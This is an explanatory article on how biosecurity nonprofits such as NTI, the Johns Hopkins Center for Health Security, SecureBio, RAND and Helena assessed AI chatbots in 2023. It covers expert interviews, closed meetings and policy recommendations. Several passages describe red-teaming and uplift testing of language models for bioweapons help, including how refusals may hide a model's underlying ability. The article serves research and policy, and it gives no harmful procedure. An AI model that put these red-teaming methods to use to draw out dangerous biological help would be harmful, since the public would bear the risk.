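# How biosecurity nonprofits responded to chatbots in 2023: testing and commentary

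## The organisations, the chatbots of 2023, and what counts as a test

Biosecurity is the work of preventing people from using biology to cause harm. Most organisations in the field also prepare for natural pandemics and laboratory accidents. A handful of nonprofits in the United States and the United Kingdom do this work alongside governments. In 2023 they had to assess AI chatbots, which had reached the general public only in late 2022. Some interviewed experts, held closed meetings or wrote policy advice. A few had people use chatbots and recorded what happened. Whether these groups produced their own evidence or mainly passed on AI companies' findings depends partly on what counts as a test and which organisations are included.

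### Why chatbots worried people who study biological weapons

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025). OpenAI (2022) offered it free as a research preview and said the dialogue format let users ask follow-up questions and let the system refuse inappropriate requests. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Rival chatbots, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, appeared the same year.

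Concern about how many people could misuse biology predates ChatGPT. In 2019 researchers at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that, less than four and a half years after its discovery, a new biotechnology becomes accessible to many people with fairly little skill or money, as summarised in the Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*. In November 2022 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), forecast in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled individuals would have access to the information needed to start a pandemic on their own. His forecast concerned people with scientific training, but chatbots raised the possibility that people without it could also get specialist knowledge, on request and in plain words.

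In *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) argue that LLMs could help a person with little expertise learn the basics of the life sciences faster, because they summarise a wide range of public information and are designed to be easy to use. This help is limited because the models depend on public information and are most accurate about methods that many people have already described. They also make up convincing false statements, which a novice would struggle to notice.

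Carter and colleagues also listed obstacles that would remain even for someone with good information: money, infrastructure, access to materials, and tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is practical laboratory skill that is hard to learn from text, and many steps in laboratory work depend on it.

Researchers disagree about how far this obstacle protects the public. In *Request for Information by NIST on its E.O. 14110 Responsibilities*, a letter to the US standards agency, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) suggested that an LLM might tutor a novice much as a more advanced scientist would, although they judged that the models of the time did not seem to increase biological risk significantly. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025), of the think tank RAND, questioned how much protection tacit knowledge gives.

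Chatbots were only one part of AIxBio, the field's name for the meeting of AI and the life sciences. Biodesign tools, the other main part, learn from biological data such as protein sequences and help their users, mainly specialists, design molecules. Carter and colleagues thought these tools might one day produce harmful designs not found in nature, but that the LLMs of 2023 were unlikely to go beyond the published literature. The fear is therefore that biodesign tools could let experts do something worse than before, and that chatbots could let more people do what experts already can. Chatbots were also far easier to try out, since anyone with an internet connection could use one.

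The worry has since affected how companies release their products. In 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, explain that the company designed these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons, and described the step as precautionary.

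### The organisations

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Its biology programme, NTI | bio, deals mostly with governments and international bodies. NTI's *Global Biological Policy & Programs* lists among its projects the Global Health Security Index, a comparison of 195 countries' health security first published in 2019. It also lists dialogues between senior officials and efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

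D.A. Henderson, who had led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 1998. The Center is best known for exercises in which officials and experts act out a crisis. One of them, Dark Winter, simulated a smallpox attack on the United States, and the Center's *Our History* says it strongly influenced the government's decision to buy a national stock of vaccine. The Center's ordinary output includes policy analyses, meeting reports, testimony and a peer-reviewed journal (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security brochure, 2022).

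The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a think tank in Whitehall, London's government district. It advises the British government on what its *About* page calls extreme risks, meaning high-impact threats with global reach. Its three areas of work are biosecurity, AI and general risk management. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), which is typical of its earlier work, discusses how the country could prepare better for such events. CLTR's researchers wrote the report with academics from Oxford and Cambridge.

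SecureBio, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is younger and more technical. Esvelt co-founded it, and it keeps close ties to Sculpting Evolution, a research group at MIT. According to tax-filing data in Impala's *SECUREBIO INC*, in the second half of 2022 it was looking for unknown diseases in wastewater, studying a type of ultraviolet light that could clean indoor air, and working on SecureDNA, a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA. None of these projects concerned chatbots. During 2023 SecureBio enlarged its technical team to study the misuse of AI, and by 2025 all the leading AI developers were citing its tests in their safety documents, according to SecureBio.

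RAND is much older and studies a much wider range of subjects. It began in 1946 as a project of the US Army Air Forces at an aircraft manufacturer and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. RAND's *Our History* covers nuclear deterrence, an early design for a communications network, housing vouchers and the largest health policy study in American history. According to RAND, clients and grantmakers largely determine its research topics, so biological weapons are one subject among many.

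Helena is harder to classify because it pursues solutions to global problems through separate projects and runs some of them through a nonprofit foundation. Biosecurity is one of these. Helena's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* describes a review that started in January 2023, in which staff consulted nearly 100 experts over six months. It also describes a meeting of senior figures that Helena convened at the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Bellagio, Italy.

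Gryphon Scientific was a for-profit consultancy with government and commercial clients, though it is often mentioned alongside the nonprofits and could easily be mistaken for one. The US National Institutes of Health had hired it to weigh the risks and benefits of "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that may make a virus more transmissible or more harmful. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, prepared for a US Senate forum, the firm's founder said that it had worked with LLM developers since February 2023 and that Anthropic had made the first approach (Casagrande, 2023). Gryphon's staff also collaborated with RAND on its study of chatbots, which adds to the confusion. In April 2024 Deloitte (2024) announced that it had bought substantially all of the firm's assets.

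### Four kinds of response

Commentary interprets evidence without adding test results. It includes reports, meetings, testimony and advice to governments. *AIxBio*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's list of its AI work, has two such items by the Center for 2023: its director's November testimony on AI in health care, and the main points from a meeting on AI and biotechnology in December.

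An expert-opinion study systematically collects specialists' judgements through interviews or workshops. One example is NTI's report, for which Carter and colleagues drew on interviews with more than 30 people. These studies can address questions that no experiment could settle at the time, such as what models might do in five years. Their findings are still opinions about chatbots, and NTI's interviewees disagreed about how large the risk was and which tools posed most of it.

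A test here is any exercise in which people give a model tasks and record what it does or what they achieve with it. Many tests are uncontrolled, meaning they have no comparison group. In 2023 a class of students spent an hour finding out what chatbots would tell them about pandemic risks. The exercise was linked to SecureBio through Esvelt. Helena cited an academic exercise of this kind as a warning, but conceded that the students might have reached the same results without AI if they had more training and time.

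A controlled test compares people who have the model with similar people who have only other sources. RAND randomly assigned teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and an LLM (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that there were 15 teams of three people.

A controlled test measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot helps beginners repair bicycle gears. Ten beginners get an hour with the chatbot, and seven of them end up with working gears. Repair videos have been online for years, so some of the seven might have succeeded without the chatbot, and the researcher needs a comparison group to measure how much it helped.

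So the researcher finds ten more beginners and gives them the same hour with only the internet. If six of them succeed, the chatbot group did better by one person, a difference that luck could easily produce. If only one succeeds, the difference is six people, and the chatbot very probably helped. The chatbot group scored seven out of ten in both cases, so nobody could tell from that score alone whether the chatbot was useful.

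The comparison can still go wrong. If three keen cyclists happen to land in the chatbot group, their skill will look like an effect of the chatbot. Random assignment makes this less likely, though it works better with a hundred participants than with ten. The baseline matters too. A chatbot will look far more helpful compared with no resources than compared with a search engine, which a would-be attacker already has.

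Controlled tests also measure uplift only on the task participants are given. The teams in RAND's study planned on paper, so the results could show whether chatbots helped with planning, but not how the same people might do in a laboratory, where tacit knowledge matters.

Red-teaming means having experts play the part of a misuser to find out what harm a model could help with. People use the term for both sorts of test, so the label alone does not show whether a test could detect uplift. When Anthropic hired Gryphon to red-team its models, the firm's scientists wrote several dozen questions, put each one to the models at least ten times and checked the answers. This procedure shows what information a model can provide. Casagrande wrote that the exercise alone could not show whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a search engine or even a library would have supplied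 it just as well. RAND's researchers also called their study red-teaming, but it had a comparison group.

### Who counts, and whose work

Any count of what biosecurity nonprofits did in 2023 depends on which groups are included, and university-linked groups, for example, are hard to classify. The Johns Hopkins Center calls itself a nongovernment organisation but is also part of the university's school of public health, as the EA Forum's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* points out. SecureBio is a separate nonprofit, but it overlaps with MIT. Its early-detection project began in Esvelt's research group in 2021 and moved to SecureBio in stages, and all three signatories of its letter to the standards agency listed MIT positions under their names. One can reasonably describe an exercise in an MIT classroom as either SecureBio's work or the university's.

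General think tanks pose the opposite problem, since they are clearly independent but less clearly focused on biosecurity. RAND studies a very wide range of subjects, CLTR and Helena also have wide remits, and NTI works on nuclear threats as well as biological ones. Counting only organisations devoted mainly to biosecurity would exclude RAND and its controlled test from the tally. Excluding organisations with university ties as well would leave hardly any to discuss. Gryphon was a business, so it does not qualify under any definition, but its part in RAND's study means that it still has to be discussed.

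It also matters whether unpublished tests count. Biosecurity specialists may withhold results because of what they call information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. A detailed account of what a chatbot got right, for example, could guide the next user. For this reason, Casagrande gave the senators only "a high-level summary of what can be shared publicly."

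Some of the work done in 2023 reached officials as demonstrations or briefings rather than studies. According to an article on the MIT Media Lab's website, Esvelt helped to prepare a demonstration of what ChatGPT could provide, and a colleague took it to a White House meeting on biological risks. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) opens with a very similar scene, in which Casagrande briefs White House officials. But a demonstration has no comparison group, and outsiders cannot check its method or repeat it. Counting such work gives the groups credit for evidence that nobody else can examine, but leaving it out may understate how much they did.

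## The Nuclear Threat Initiative's interview-based report

In October 2023 NTI published *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*. Carter and four co-authors asked specialists what AI models could do in biology, what harm might follow and how to reduce it. The study did not include any tests of the models.

The study covers LLMs, biodesign tools and automated science, which is the use of AI for steps in the research process, such as generating hypotheses or controlling laboratory robots. So chatbots take up only a few pages of the findings, although several of the recommendations apply to them.

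### How NTI gathered its evidence

NTI's team first interviewed more than 30 experts using a prepared set of questions. In August 2023, the team held a virtual workshop where interviewees and some additional experts discussed the preliminary findings and recommendations. The report's outside reviewers included people at two biotechnology companies, Twist Bioscience and Serotiny, as well as at Gryphon Scientific and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

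An appendix names 27 participants. Sorted by employer, they fall into these groups:

| Employer | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 4 | Google DeepMind (2), Anthropic (1), OpenAI (1) |
| Gryphon Scientific | 2 | Its managing director and its head of research |
| RAND | 2 | Its chief executive and an information scientist |
| US government | 2 | White House science office, National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases |
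| Biotechnology companies | 3 | Twist Bioscience, Arzeda, ThinkingNode Life Science |
| Biosecurity and research-policy groups | 3 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Council on Strategic Risks, Engineering Biology Research Consortium |
| University researchers known for biosecurity work | 2 | Kevin Esvelt (MIT), Jonas Sandbrink (Oxford) |
| Other scientists at universities and research institutes | 9 | Mostly in the UK and the US |

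The appendix lists fewer people than NTI interviewed, so some interviewees remain anonymous. It also does not distinguish interviewees from people who only attended the workshop.

Some participants worked for organisations that tested chatbots. Gryphon red-teamed models for Anthropic, which also had an employee on the list of participants. RAND published its controlled study in 2024. Esvelt, the co-founder of SecureBio, is listed under his MIT affiliation, and his students tried out chatbots in class in 2023.

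Some opinions in the study may therefore rest on test results and others on brief use of ChatGPT, and readers can seldom tell which. Carter and colleagues attribute views to "many experts", "several" or "a few" without giving numbers, and "many" could mean 12 people or 25. They occasionally mention a field, as when they report the doubts of experts in laboratory bioscience. Leaving out names probably helped company staff and officials speak freely, but it also prevents anyone from checking what a given opinion was based on. Their description of the method also doesn't explain how they chose the interviewees, and even exact numbers would describe only this group rather than the whole field.

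Two Google DeepMind employees took part in the study, their colleagues reviewed the report, and one of the two participants spoke at the London launch. The only other speakers listed in NTI's *Report Launch* were one of the authors and a Twist Bioscience scientist who had also been a participant and reviewer. A company that sells LLMs has a stake in which safeguards governments require, and a few interviewees noted that mandatory safeguards might serve the larger developers' commercial interests. The authors would have learned less about LLMs without talking to the people who build them. Nothing in the study suggests that Google DeepMind's comments changed a finding, but its review is a weaker check than one by people with nothing to gain.

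### What the interviewees thought about chatbots

Nearly all the experts thought a malicious person could use an LLM to get information about causing harm with biology. They disagreed about how useful that information would be. Some argued that LLMs gather information faster but add very little to what people could already find by searching the internet.

Several experts thought LLMs could quickly give a newcomer the understanding of an undergraduate or even a doctoral student. The sceptics could still be right, because the newcomer might have learned just as much from a search engine and some videos. Settling the matter would take a controlled test with a comparison group that used only the internet.

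The experts disagreed about how much tacit knowledge, or practical skill, an LLM could pass on and about how much an attacker would need. Two experts could therefore differ on how much laboratory skill chatbots teach but agree about the overall danger, if the one who thought they teach hardly any also thought that an attack required little.

The experts were concerned about people with some biology training as well as novices. They expected LLMs to help people trained in one area of biology move into a related one. Such people could find the information without a chatbot, though perhaps more slowly. They would be better than novices at spotting a chatbot's mistakes, and they might already have laboratory skills and access to equipment. A test that recruited only novices would not measure how much a chatbot helps this group.

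Carter and colleagues adapted a diagram by Sandbrink that contrasts chatbots, which could enable more attackers, with biodesign tools, which could enable worse attacks.

Academics among the interviewees said that their students often used chatbots for studying and assignments. Interviewees who asked chatbots more technical questions themselves found the answers imprecise or inaccurate. Apart from a few published sources, such as the MIT classroom exercise, these accounts are the closest the report comes to test results on chatbots and biology. The report does not record what the interviewees asked, how many answers were wrong or how the students would have managed without a chatbot.

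These opinions were about the models of mid-2023 and were also bound to date quickly. The LLMs the interviewees knew had rudimentary reasoning abilities and often failed at tasks with several steps. Multiple experts expected more powerful computer chips to bring a significant jump in early 2024. Some AI experts, though not all, thought developers would greatly reduce the problem of invented facts within five years. Even interviewees who thought chatbots added little therefore had reason to expect better models soon.

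Interviews are a good way to find out what informed people believe and where they disagree. A reader of this study in late 2023 could learn that specialists took misuse seriously but disagreed about how chatbots compared with web search and how much tacit knowledge mattered. These disagreements were useful because they showed which experiments were worth running.

The interviews could not show whether a chatbot actually helps anyone. If all 30 experts had agreed that it did, that would have been a reason to investigate further, but they might all have read the same few papers and made the same mistake. Carter and colleagues did not try to bring the group to a consensus, and they stated that the recommendations were their own and did not necessarily reflect the experts' views.

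### The recommendations, and who should test the models

The authors made six recommendations. They urged national governments to find faster ways to make rules, by trying several approaches at once and setting end dates for experimental bodies. They wanted AI developers and biosecurity experts to study measures of uncertain value, such as limiting access to biodesign tools, computing power or certain kinds of data. They also wanted governments to strengthen the screening of synthetic DNA orders, including through legal requirements, and to encourage other life sciences suppliers to check their customers. Finally, they called for much higher spending on pandemic preparedness, including on AI tools for detecting outbreaks early.

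The remaining two recommendations were to adopt existing guardrails widely and to set up an international forum. Guardrails are measures that make a model harder to misuse. Carter and colleagues thought four kinds were ready for wide use: evaluations (tests of a model), ways for users to report hazards, technical safeguards that limit harmful answers, and controls on access to the model. They wanted teams with expertise in AI, biosecurity and microbiology to begin evaluations, including red-teaming, before a model became widely available.

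Nearly all the experts thought it important to evaluate models before release, but they were unsure how to do it or what would count as a "safe" model. A set of dangerous test questions would itself be an information hazard, so one idea was to replace sensitive material with less sensitive stand-ins. Some experts warned that safeguards might work on the stand-ins but miss the real risks. Others pointed to legal and ethical limits on how far testers could go. The experts doubted that testing before release would reveal every form of misuse, so a few suggested monitoring models afterwards.

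A table at the end of the recommendations sets out roles for governments, AI developers, life scientists, biosecurity organisations, funders and the proposed forum. One of the tasks listed is evaluating models before release. In the accompanying text, this falls mainly to the developers, who were already red-teaming their own models or hiring others to do it. Governments might set up or pay for third-party evaluations, because the existing ones were ad hoc and inconsistent and some developers lacked the expertise.

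The report gives biosecurity organisations more of a supporting role. It suggests that they help spread guardrails more widely, and that civil society in general bring experts together to develop resources and best practices. Biosecurity specialists would also join the evaluation teams, since many AI developers cannot tell which biological information is dangerous. Nonprofits would therefore mostly help companies test their models. The report does not rule out independent testing by nonprofits, but it does not prioritise it.

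At the proposed forum, AI developers from industry and academia would meet regularly with biosecurity experts from government and civil society to share best practices and discuss new risks. Some LLM developers already consulted biosecurity experts but had few opportunities to learn from one another. The interviewees disagreed about how open such cooperation should be. Wide membership would bring in developers from outside the West but would also make information hazards harder to contain. Companies might also be unwilling to explain how their safeguards worked.

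NTI launched the study alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit, and the government cited it in a discussion paper for the summit. NTI's press release for the launch, *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*, was less cautious than the study's findings. In it, co-author Nicole Wheeler said that LLMs had made information about manipulating biological systems easily accessible to a wide population. NTI did not mention in the release that the experts were divided on whether LLMs offered much more than a web search.

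### From proposal to forum

NTI soon began creating the forum and held a first planning meeting on 11 January 2024. NTI reported that more than 25 people attended the online inaugural meeting in April, including representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India and Nigeria. The forum later became the AIxBio Global Forum.

In June, NTI brought more than 25 experts to Cambridge, England, to discuss two papers, a research agenda and a plan for the forum. The participants supported the forum and suggested pilot projects for making biodesign tools safer.

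According to NTI's *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (2024), AI developers were doing most of the work on evaluation methods for LLMs together with biosecurity experts, and the new British and American AI safety institutes were doing more and more of it. The only nonprofit test NTI named in this part of the agenda was a benchmark, or standard set of scored questions, from the Center for AI Safety, which is not a biosecurity organisation. NTI mentioned the Johns Hopkins Center there for its work on law and policy. It did not list RAND's controlled study, although RAND had already published it.

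Biodesign tools had received even less attention, and NTI found very little discussion of how to evaluate them. It counted itself, RAND, the Johns Hopkins Center and CLTR among the groups with some interest in doing so, but saw little coordinated effort.

NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024) compares seven existing organisations, including the World Economic Forum and the United Nations agency for civil aviation. A UN body would have more authority, but the aviation agency takes about two years to develop a standard, and NTI doubted that countries would agree to create a new body for AI. The paper therefore recommends an independent nonprofit, at least to begin with, and sets a goal of giving the forum dedicated staff within two to three years. In 2026 the forum was still an NTI project, with more than 25 members, according to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*. Members who chose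 to be named publicly include people from Google DeepMind, RAND, Twist Bioscience and Tianjin University.

Two working groups, with more than 50 experts in total, met online in autumn 2024. Teran, a consultant to NTI, reported that the group on risk assessment and evaluations wanted standard methods for evaluating models and ways for third parties to carry out the evaluations. The other group discussed biodesign tools. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, published that November, drew on interviews with more than 20 experts and then on comments from a meeting of specialists, much as Carter and colleagues' report had in 2023.

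The forum's best-known product is a public statement from July 2025. More than 35 people had signed it when NTI announced it, and others could add their names later. The signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. Esvelt, Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center, Cassidy Nelson of CLTR and an Anthropic employee also signed.

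NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* warns that AI is likely to make it easier for malicious people to cause harm with biology. It says AI could also increase the harm they can do and weaken defences such as disease surveillance. Without adequate guardrails, it says, AI might help someone design a pathogen worse than any in nature within a few years, though it calls the timing uncertain.

This is hard to compare with the divided opinions of 2023, though it sounds firmer. The statement covers AI tools for biology in general, and people sign a statement because they already agree with it, whereas NTI's interviewees had no common text to accept or reject. The statement is commentary, with no test results. NTI's accompanying announcement, *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, recommended investment in guardrails, incentives from research funders and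 government support for best practices, but did not call specifically for more tests of chatbots. NTI also presented the statement to diplomats at an event in Geneva during a 2025 meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention.

### NTI's work in 2026

In 2026 NTI began publishing surveys of the field, called horizon scans, which are due every six months. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, they draw on published research and company disclosures, contributions from about 10 to 20 experts, and comments on the draft from one of the forum's working groups. The scans report other people's test results. For instance, NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) cites a *Nature Communications* study as evidence that specialised tools still outperform large general-purpose biological models on specific tasks.

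NTI came closer to testing in August, when it set up a working group on how to evaluate AI models with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. SecureBio gave technical advice. The members work for Chinese, American, British and EU organisations that design or run biological tests of AI. NTI does not publish their names, and they may discuss only public information. The group will not test models or certify anyone else's tests. SecureBio does test models, and gives GPT-5.6 Sol as its most recent example of one it assessed before release.

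The group's task is to work out when test results are comparable and what they can prove. Testers may get different scores from the same model because they used different settings, such as how much reasoning the model does, and they do not always report those settings. A low score may also mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. A refusal shows that the chatbot's safeguards worked in that setting, but the underlying model may still be able to answer.

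NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) treats uplift studies as a separate method, with the usual cautions about participants, tasks, baselines and sample size. But neither uplift studies nor the other methods measure biological risk directly. To infer risk from a test score, someone has to specify the attacker and the obstacle they face, then show that the model removes or weakens that obstacle. For example, a model might answer more biology questions correctly than its predecessor, but this would add little danger if the attacker still lacked materials and laboratory skills.

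The group plans to produce a research agenda, a classification of evaluations and a standard form for reporting results. It also plans an exercise in which all the participants decide how they would respond to the same test result. NTI wants to learn whether people reach different decisions because they read the evidence differently, imagine different attackers or tolerate different levels of risk. Carter and colleagues' interviewees may have disagreed about chatbots for any of these reasons, but the 2023 study does not show which.

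## Closed meetings of companies, officials and biosecurity experts

NTI's online workshop in August 2023 was one step in a longer study. A meeting was a much larger part of that year's AI work for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and for Helena.

People in the field call this kind of meeting a convening. An organiser chooses a question, invites people who seldom discuss it together, sets a confidentiality rule and usually publishes a summary. AI companies knew their models, biosecurity experts knew which abilities would be dangerous, and only officials could make rules. All three groups had reasons to say little in public. For instance, companies compete with one another, and biosecurity experts worry about information hazards.

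Participants in a closed meeting may bring chatbot test results and leave with different ideas about what to test next, but the meeting itself does not measure what a chatbot can do.

### The Johns Hopkins meeting of 29 November 2023

The Center held its meeting in Washington, a month after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order required companies to report the results of any red-teaming of their most powerful models, but it did not require them to do any, as the Center's director, Tom Inglesby, had told a Senate subcommittee earlier that month (Inglesby (2023), in *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*). The Center therefore asked its guests what the law should require beyond the order, and how to hold the companies that develop and deploy models accountable.

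An appendix to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023) lists all 51 participants. Of these, 23 worked for governments: ten at the White House, nine in the US departments of State, Defense, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security, and four in the UK Cabinet Office, who joined remotely. Six AI companies sent nine people: two each from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and one each from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Seven participants were the Center's own staff and four came from RAND. The other eight included one person each from CLTR, Gryphon Scientific and MIT.

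Gryphon and RAND tested chatbots, so some of these people knew about tests firsthand or through close colleagues. Anjali Gopal, the participant from MIT, later joined Esvelt in signing the letter to the US standards agency.

The programme ran from ten in the morning until three in the afternoon:

| Time | Session | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:30 | Welcome | Introductions and the two main questions |
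| 10:30–11:00 | Priorities | Which AIxBio risks it is most important to prevent |
| 11:00–11:30 | Precedents | Lessons from governing other new technologies |
| 11:30–12:45 | First group discussion | Which models should face compulsory evaluations, red-teaming and audits; what makes these work; how to carry out the executive order |
| 1:00–2:00 | Second group discussion | Other possible requirements, such as limits on training data; international rules; how much risk to accept |
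| 2:00–2:50 | Third group discussion | What should happen when a test finds a serious risk; penalties; liability for harm |

The three group discussions took just over three hours in total, or less than four minutes per participant. The Center did not schedule a session for presenting test results, though participants could have described some during the discussions. Participants spent most of the time on LLMs and similar general-purpose models and said little about biodesign tools.

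### The four takeaways

The Center published its conclusions on 19 December. In the first, it asked the agencies carrying out the executive order to prioritize pandemic-level threats over other AIxBio risks. It defined these threats as AI helping someone create, deliberately or by accident, a pathogen that could spread widely among people, animals or plants. The Center thought that weapons that kill many people without spreading from person to person also deserved attention, but that new legal requirements should start with threats that might be impossible to stop.

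In its second and most demanding takeaway, the Center wanted the US government to forbid the release of a new or updated "highly capable" model until experts had evaluated and red-teamed it for substantial pandemic risks and the developer had dealt with any they found. The Center wanted independent evaluators, some with expertise in biology, to take part and to consider what the model might become able to do after release, when users give it new data or connect it to other software. It also proposed mandatory no-blame incident reporting, independent audits, and government spot checks. It asked the government to define "highly capable" with technical help from developers and biosecurity experts.

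In its third takeaway, the Center called for a lasting forum where the public and private sectors could share sensitive material, including red-teaming results, because developers understood their models best while biosecurity experts inside and outside government were better placed to judge the threats. The Center also said companies needed clear biosecurity priorities from the government.

The fourth was a federal liability law. Developers and deployers that fell below a legal standard of care would be liable for harm, while those with responsible practices would get some protection but not blanket immunity. The Center suggested considering strict liability for catastrophes, which would make a company pay even if it had not been careless. It also suggested that the law could override conflicting state laws.

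The Center described the risk as "nascent", said that important empirical questions remained unresolved, and called it unclear how far general-purpose models would lower the barriers to making biological weapons. It still wanted compulsory safety measures immediately, because the models were improving quickly. One argument for this position is that compulsory evaluations would supply some of the missing evidence. A ban on release is harder to design with so little evidence, because somebody has to decide how much help from a model is too much, and in 2023 hardly anyone had measured how much help the models gave.

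### What the public record can prove

The meeting was not for attribution, so the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security named the participants but did not link any remark to a person or employer. It said that the takeaways were its own views and did not represent a consensus. In its press release, the Center (2023) added that the participants had focused on sharing perspectives.

The published account is therefore good evidence of who came, what the Center asked them and what the Center concluded, but not evidence that any company agreed. Two Meta employees attended a meeting after which the Center recommended a ban on releasing untested models, but outsiders cannot tell whether they argued against it. Outsiders also cannot tell whether anyone described unpublished red-teaming results, or whether such results influenced the Center.

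The first takeaway and the core of the second predate the meeting. Three weeks earlier, Inglesby had asked Congress to give pandemic-level risks the highest priority and to make red-teaming and evaluation compulsory. The three recommendations in his testimony did not include the forum or the liability law. The November discussion may have prompted those two ideas, but the Center may equally have had them in mind when it drew up the agenda, which already included a question on liability.

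### What became of the Center's plans

The Center announced that in 2024 it would look into creating the forum, help set it up if possible, and propose regulatory and liability frameworks. It also planned to consult the participants again. It did not plan to test any models itself.

The forum made little visible progress. In December 2024, a year after the meeting, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, was collecting advice on AI models for biology and chemistry. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) still listed the creation of a public-private forum for sharing information among its main recommendations to the institute. The Center's list of AI work, which runs to June 2026, consists of papers, testimony, consultation replies and policy summaries, and includes neither the launch of a forum nor a test of a chatbot.

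Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, four months before the Washington meeting. According to the forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*, members are trying to reach a common understanding of biological threats, safety evaluations and risk thresholds, with help from outside scientists.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sorts information from tests into what companies should publish, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep to themselves. The second category is close to what the Center had in mind, but the tiers came out of discussions in an industry body, and the Center had wanted the government or civil society to create the forum. NTI's working group on evaluations is not a place to share such information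 either, because its members may not discuss confidential results.

The Center pursued its second plan, on regulation, mainly through consultation replies and journal articles. There is less evidence of work on the third plan, on liability. No title on the Center's list mentions liability, although some of the consultation replies may discuss it.

### Helena's meeting at Bellagio

In 2022, Helena lobbied senior US officials against DEEP VZN, a $125 million government-funded programme to collect unknown viruses from wildlife and publish their genetic sequences. Scientists and politicians also objected, and the US Agency for International Development ended the programme in July 2023. Helena says the episode drew it further into biosecurity.

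Helena's meeting on AI lasted two and a half days. Helena does not give the date, but the meeting grew out of the review of expert opinion that began in January 2023, and Inglesby dates the resulting statement to July. The meeting therefore took place between January and July, several months before the Washington meeting and the executive order.

Much less is known about who attended. Helena describes the participants as senior leaders from industry, government, think tanks and academia, many of whom spoke under the Chatham House Rule because of their government positions. Under this rule, participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who else attended. Helena published a list of experts who endorsed the statement, but some of them may not have attended the meeting.

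Mark Dybul, a physician and member of Helena, wrote the statement, drawing on contributions from the participants. He wanted governments to set up public-private task forces on AI at the highest level, with technical working groups under them, and to fund and structure them in ways that protect them from undue influence. He also recommended compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, stricter oversight of research on dangerous pathogens, stronger safety norms, and more investment in detecting and responding to outbreaks.

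One of the six recommendations covers both chatbots and biodesign tools. Dybul suggested that the task forces consider controlling access to powerful models, perhaps by checking who the customers are. The working groups would develop ways to test and evaluate models and consider liability and regulation. Like the Center, Dybul thought others should organise testing, but Dybul wanted bodies attached to governments to develop the methods, while the Center wanted independent evaluators to assess each model before its release.

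In its account of the statement, Helena says that AI tools "will expand access" to pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, without saying how much or how soon. The Center, writing some months later, still considered the size of the effect an open question. Nothing in Helena's account suggests that its participants had seen stronger evidence, and the only example it gives of a chatbot in use is the uncontrolled MIT classroom exercise.

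Helena also says that the statement and the discussions around it influenced US executive orders on AI, testimony to the Senate and reports published for the British AI Safety Summit, and links these claims to the October order, Inglesby's testimony and NTI's report. The testimony provides some support, since Inglesby cited the statement in a footnote about gaps in DNA screening, then recommended compulsory screening in words very close to Dybul's. But Inglesby also told the senators that the Center and others had already been calling for such a framework.

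There is less evidence for the other two claims. Carter and colleagues do not cite the statement in their endnotes, and executive orders do not list their sources. Helena briefed officials at the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, so it may well have had some influence in private. Any such influence is hard to confirm because of the confidentiality that made officials willing to attend.

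### Other meetings

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, held an online meeting on AI and the Biological Weapons Convention on 14 November 2023. The meeting was a rehearsal for a scientific advisory body that the treaty's members were considering, and was meant to narrow down the questions for a smaller group of experts. That group, 38 people from 32 countries, met in Trieste, Italy, in February 2024. Both meetings were by invitation and under the Chatham House Rule.

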